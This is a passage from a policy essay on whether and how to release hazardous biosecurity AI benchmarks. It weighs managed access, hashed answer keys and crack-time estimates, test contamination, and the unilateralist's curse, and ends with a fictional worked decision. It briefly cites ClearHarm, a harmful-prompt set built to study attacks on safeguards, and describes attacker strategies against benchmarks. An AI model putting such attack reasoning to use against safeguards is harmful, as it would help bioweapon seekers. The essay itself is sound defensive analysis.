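*Access on application* controls who can read the tasks but not what they learn from them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) calls the equivalent for software "managed access". A hostile applicant who is approved gets everything the holder sends, so the holder should still remove the layers that applicants don't need.

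In *testing run by the holder*, a developer gives the holder access to a model and gets back the results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, does some of this testing. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that it assessed models for leading AI companies before release. If the holder accepts unlimited submissions, a developer who sends in 100 versions of a model and keeps the highest scorer is slowly training on the test without seeing any of the tasks. The holder can reduce this risk by capping the number of attempts and rounding the scores.

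Developers' reports often give *scores only*, which leaves readers little basis for judging the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM checklist. All three included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while the reports on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 did the reverse. None of the three met seven of the checklist's criteria.

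Shevlane and colleagues suggest even coarser reports between rival developers, who would tell each other only that a model had passed a danger threshold and wait until release to share more. This hides the result labels well, but the reader must trust both the threshold and the test.

*No disclosure* is less safe than it looks, because other teams who don't know the work exists may repeat it, creating more copies that could leak. Disclosure laws in California and the EU also rule out this option for the largest developers.

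### Hashed answers

A *hash function* turns any text into a string of characters called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but working backwards from a hash to the text is impractical. Websites use hash functions to check passwords without storing them in readable form. Bricman applies the idea to answer keys, so that a developer can check an answer without being able to look up the correct one.

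1. Several experts write questions with answers. Each expert hashes the answer together with its question. The question acts as a *salt*, extra text that makes the hash specific to that question. Without it, an attacker could hash a long list of likely answers once and compare the list with every question in the collection.
2. The experts send their questions and hashes to an auditor, who never sees the answers.
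3. The auditor sends each question to the other experts, without the hash. They answer it, or leave it blank if they aren't confident, and hash their answers in the same way.
4. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes don't match.
5. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer puts the questions to a model, hashes its answers and counts the matches.

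The hash function is deliberately slow. With the settings Bricman suggests, one core of an ordinary 2023 processor computes about one hash a minute. This inconveniences an honest developer, who needs nearly 17 hours on one core to score a model on 1,000 questions, but it is the main obstacle to an attacker trying to guess the answers.

Hashing protects answers well enough only if each question has many plausible answers. At one minute per guess on one core, a yes-or-no question takes at most two minutes to crack and a four-option question at most four, so hashing could not have protected WMDP. One core could crack all 3,668 of its questions in about ten days. If the answer is one of 10,000 chemical names, trying them all takes a week on one core, or 100 minutes on 100 cores.

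A language model makes guessing faster because the attacker can try its most likely answers first. If the right answer is among the model's first 50, one processor core will find it within an hour. Bricman replies that such a model already contains the knowledge to some extent, though he accepts that confirming a guess is of some use to an attacker. It may be very useful, because bad advice probably caused many of the failures in the 2025 laboratory trial, and a file of hashes would let a novice check which of a model's answers are right.

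The method also needs short, exact answers. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, so "Five minutes" would not match "5 min". Experts can ask for the standard name of a chemical, but not for an explanation, a plan or a diagnosis of a failed experiment. The method is therefore unsuitable for most tasks in the style of Lu and colleagues, where a second model judges a long reply.

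Getting experts to agree is also difficult. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged only 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions chosen to match their own specialties. If two other experts each had an independent 22% chance of matching the author's answer, fewer than 5% of such questions would pass the auditor's filter. SecureBio also found a few cases where AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. Outsiders can work out who is right if the key is readable, but if it is hashed they see only that the model failed.

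Even when hashing works perfectly, anyone can read the questions. Hashing does not affect selection, coverage or linking, and an attacker who wants the steps in order can have a model sort the file. Bricman offers two partial remedies.

One option is to dilute the sensitive questions with false leads. But if only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90% while missing every question that does. The other option is to release the questions in stages, with the correct answers to one batch forming the key that unlocks the next. People who can't answer the first batch never see the rest, though the first batch will attract all the attention.

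Hashing the answers makes training on the collection slower, since each check takes a minute and returns only right or wrong. It can't stop a developer from lying about a score. On balance, it suits a small set of factual questions written by experts and is of little use for several thousand machine-written tasks.

### What the makers of earlier collections chose

The case closest to a decision about aggregation hazard involves a corpus of published papers that Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, gathered for research on unlearning. The corpus contains the papers they had used to write WMDP's biology questions, about 24,500 of the tens of millions of biomedical papers indexed in PubMed. Anyone could already find each paper, so the only new information was which ones the experts had chosen.

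At first, researchers had to apply for the corpus using a SecureBio form. They gave their name, email address and institutions, named all collaborators who might see the papers, and promised not to pass the corpus to anyone else without permission. The check seems to have been light, because people without an institution could enter "N/A" and SecureBio told applicants to write in if nothing had arrived within 24 hours. The form probably served mainly to record who had a copy.

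Hugging Face now lists the corpus, last updated on 29 May 2025. The site lets owners require approval for downloads of listed datasets, and the collection page doesn't show whether this one requires it. The form gives no reason for the restriction, so we can only guess that the concern was selection. Anyone citing the corpus as a precedent for secrecy or openness should first check its current terms.

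WMDP's questions were public from the start. According to the project notes on Ecosyste.ms, some copies needed a password, which the team printed beside the download link. Anyone can still read those copies, but the password may stop automated crawlers from adding the questions to training data.

SecureBio has been more restrictive with its own tests. It left a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous out of the Virology Capabilities Test. In February 2026, Mueller and Donoughe described several other tests as non-public, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and said that SecureBio was licensing evaluations to several leading AI companies. At least one other developer has still used the tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from July 2026 releases of both, using 107 of the 279 questions in the virology test and all 100 in the pathogen test.

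Other researchers published everything. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) released *ClearHarm*, a set of plainly harmful requests, including some about weapons of mass destruction, to show which methods of getting past safeguards are most dangerous. Its dataset card lists 179 prompts. The *SciHazard* team released its code along with its questions.

Restrictions on access can also have little to do with danger. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) introduces VirBench, a test of how well AI agents retrieve virus sequences. Its code is public, but researchers must request the full set of questions from the authors, because a model that had seen the answers in training could recall them. *HarmfulQA* has 50 harmful questions with answers drawn from Wikipedia, and applicants need institutional credentials and must accept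 a data use agreement. *Biorisk-gym* (2026), a hackathon project that automates biology tests, takes the most cautious approach and proposes releasing its work in tiers.

| Collection | Who can get it | Reason or safeguard stated |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP questions | Anyone | Private tests limit research; experts removed sensitive questions |
| WMDP biology papers | Applicants at first; on Hugging Face by May 2025 | None on the form |
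| Virology Capabilities Test | Developers, at least | SecureBio left out the most hazardous material |
| *ClearHarm* | Anyone | Shows which attacks on safeguards are most dangerous |
| *SciHazard* | Anyone | Makes the evaluation reproducible |
| VirBench | People who ask the authors | Keeps answers out of training data |
| *HarmfulQA* | Approved applicants | The content is harmful |
| *Biorisk-gym* | Tiers, as a proposal | The tests generate highly sensitive attack protocols |

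The access rules don't match how dangerous the contents appear. Anyone can download 2,400 hazardous questions from *SciHazard*, but people must apply to get 50 questions whose answers come from an encyclopaedia. None of the reasons in the table concerns what someone could learn from the tasks together.

*SciHazard* scores models' replies partly on the *synthesis barrier*, meaning how hard it would be to combine scattered public sources into the same coherent form. A reply can therefore get a high risk rating even if every fact in it is public. Although this measure was built to judge replies, the holder of a collection could apply it to the collection before releasing it.

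### The case for openness

When they published WMDP, Li and colleagues argued that private tests limit research into measuring and reducing misuse. Private tests also tend to examine a few specific routes to harm, so a low score doesn't show that a model is safe on other routes. Without a common test, researchers couldn't compare their unlearning methods.

Publishing WMDP quickly brought corrections from outside the team. The paper appeared on 5 March 2024, and three days later the team fixed a fault in how answer options were shuffled in the cybersecurity questions, crediting an outside researcher. Comments from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI also prompted the cuts to the biology questions that April. A machine-written collection probably needs outside correction more than WMDP did, since nobody has time to check thousands of tasks properly.

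Open tests also let outsiders examine developers' safety claims. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* notes that some developers report filtering dangerous material out of their training data, but that none describe their method, how much they removed or precisely how it affected the model. The researchers used WMDP's biology questions to study the effect themselves, without needing a developer's permission. A company that controls access to a test can refuse researchers whose findings are likely to embarrass it.

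Defenders benefit too, though this is a better argument for sharing than for publishing. SecureBio gave several leading developers lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of training data. Such a list consists almost entirely of a choice of topics, and the developers could use it without anyone posting it online. But private sharing reaches only the defenders a holder already knows, which may leave out a graduate student with a good idea for a safeguard.

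### The case for restriction

Publication can't be undone, but a holder who shares a collection with only five teams can still publish it next year. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even when publication seems likely to do more good than harm on average. Suppose a team thinks publication has an 80% chance of doing 2 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 5 units of harm. Publishing now would do 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6 units of net good on average. If six months of limited access would show which case is true, and the delay would reduce the good by a quarter, waiting would do 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 units on average, because the team would publish only if it was safe.

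If the team learns nothing in those six months and publishes anyway, the delay has reduced the value from 0.6 to 0.2. Waiting is therefore a poor policy unless somebody can say what they expect to see, such as the result of a set review or the release of a better open-weight model.

Publication also puts the tasks into training data, which can distort test results in either direction. A model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is, and one trained to refuse those particular questions looks safer than it is. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some tests private and limiting their overlap with the training material. This would justify withholding part of a collection even if there were no risk of misuse.

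People can also use tasks on a hazardous subject to train a model in that subject. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), some developers have chosen not to train their models on virology data, but other people can add the data later if it is on the web. Biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it". An experiment in the WMDP paper shows how easily training can restore knowledge that a developer has removed. The team removed a small model's knowledge of cyberattacks, then raised the model's score again by training it on the team's own collection of cybersecurity text.

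Most people who favour restriction want it only for some material. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) accepts that open data speed up discovery and help others reproduce results, and says governments should be wary of putting up barriers. It asks for limits only on a narrow class of newly created data that could give AI models dangerous abilities.

It seems right for the holder of a task collection to release task text by default if an attacker could rebuild it in a week, but to withhold checked answers and labels for unreleased models unless there is a reason to release them, because the effects of a mistaken release would last.

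### When several teams face the same choice

Suppose ten teams hold the same tasks and publishing them would be a mistake. Each team decides independently and has a 10% chance of misjudging the danger and publishing. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one team publishes, the tasks are public even if the other nine withhold them.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016. It can happen even when everyone means well. Everyone's estimate of the danger contains some error, and the team that acts is the one that most underestimates the danger. A team that is keener to publish than its peers should therefore suspect that it has made a mistake, particularly if the others have the same information and have not published.

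The unilateralist's curse is weaker for material that many teams can generate, because if ten teams already have it, an attacker can probably get it too. It is more serious for expert-checked material that a holder has passed to many applicants, each of whom could publish or lose it. If each of 50 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%.

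Shared review is the obvious remedy, but its accuracy depends on the voting rule. If three reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong and the majority decides, they approve 2.8% of harmful releases and block 2.8% of harmless ones. Giving every team a veto would reverse the unilateralist's curse, because a single mistaken team could block a harmless release. With ten teams and the same independent error rate, this would happen to 65% of harmless releases.

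These figures are correct only if reviewers make mistakes independently, and three virologists from similar departments may make the same ones. At least one reviewer should come from another field, and at least one should have nothing to gain from publication. The teams also have to agree to accept the result before they know what it is.

Reviewers agree more when they are asked specific questions. For *SciHazard*, Li and colleagues had three doctoral researchers rate responses to 173 dangerous queries. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the raters scored 0.57 on overall harmfulness, 0.81 on how workable the response was, and 0.77 on how much it added to public knowledge. Members of a panel voting on whether a collection is dangerous will probably interpret the question differently.

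### A worked decision

A fictional university team has 3,000 tasks, written by an open-weight model, about a hazardous biological process with eight stages, A to H. Experts corrected the answers to 300 tasks, all on stage F, the hardest. The team also has result labels for two public models and an unreleased one that a company lent it.

Before starting, the team listed the 20 conclusions it least wanted an attacker to reach. A graduate student about as skilled as that attacker then spent a week and $1,000 building a rival collection, which contained 16 of the 20. Three of the other four appear only in the corrected answers, and the fourth appears only in the labels for the unreleased model. Three university groups want to repeat the test. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA wants to know what to look for at stage F.

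The student's rival suggests that hiding the task text would not delay a determined attacker for long. Publishing it would still give a finished list to people who would never think of making one, and would put the tasks into training data. Since only three groups have asked for the text, the team shares it with groups that apply, without headings or severity ratings. If each of the three has a 2% chance of a leak each year and deletes the file after two years, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%.

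The team keeps the corrected answers and runs the stage F tests itself, on models that the three groups submit. It gives the labels for the unreleased model to the company that lent it, and tells everyone else only whether that model passed the danger threshold. The screening company gets a short briefing on the three conclusions from stage F, which is all it needs. The team publishes the general software, a description of the method, ten tasks from stage A, and the scores for the two public models with confidence intervals and a human comparison, but withholds the prompts that name the subject.

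This plan depends on facts that could easily have been different. Two outside reviewers and one team member vote on each part of it, and the majority decides. They schedule another review for six months later.

| If this were true instead | The team would |
|---|---|
| Somebody has already published a similar set | Publish the task text, except for a private part that keeps the test useful |
| The rival contained only 4 of the 20 conclusions | Share no task text and run every test itself |
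| The three conclusions from stage F were in a textbook | Share the corrected answers with applicants too |
| A new machine made the manual work at stage F easy | Hold on to the answers, and brief more screening companies quickly |
| The tasks concerned software flaws that nearly all users had fixed | Publish the tasks and the answers |
| Nobody outside wanted the tasks | Publish the method and scores, and delete most of the tasks |
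| One of the three groups was abroad | Get export advice before sending anything |
| Six other teams had the same corrected answers | Agree on a joint decision before anyone publishes |

The plan depends most on the figure of 16 out of 20, which comes from one student's week of work. A second student might have found nine. The team should pay for another attempt before it sends out the first copy, because a lower count would make it more inclined to run every test itself. If it learned of the lower count only after sending out copies, three other groups would already have the text.
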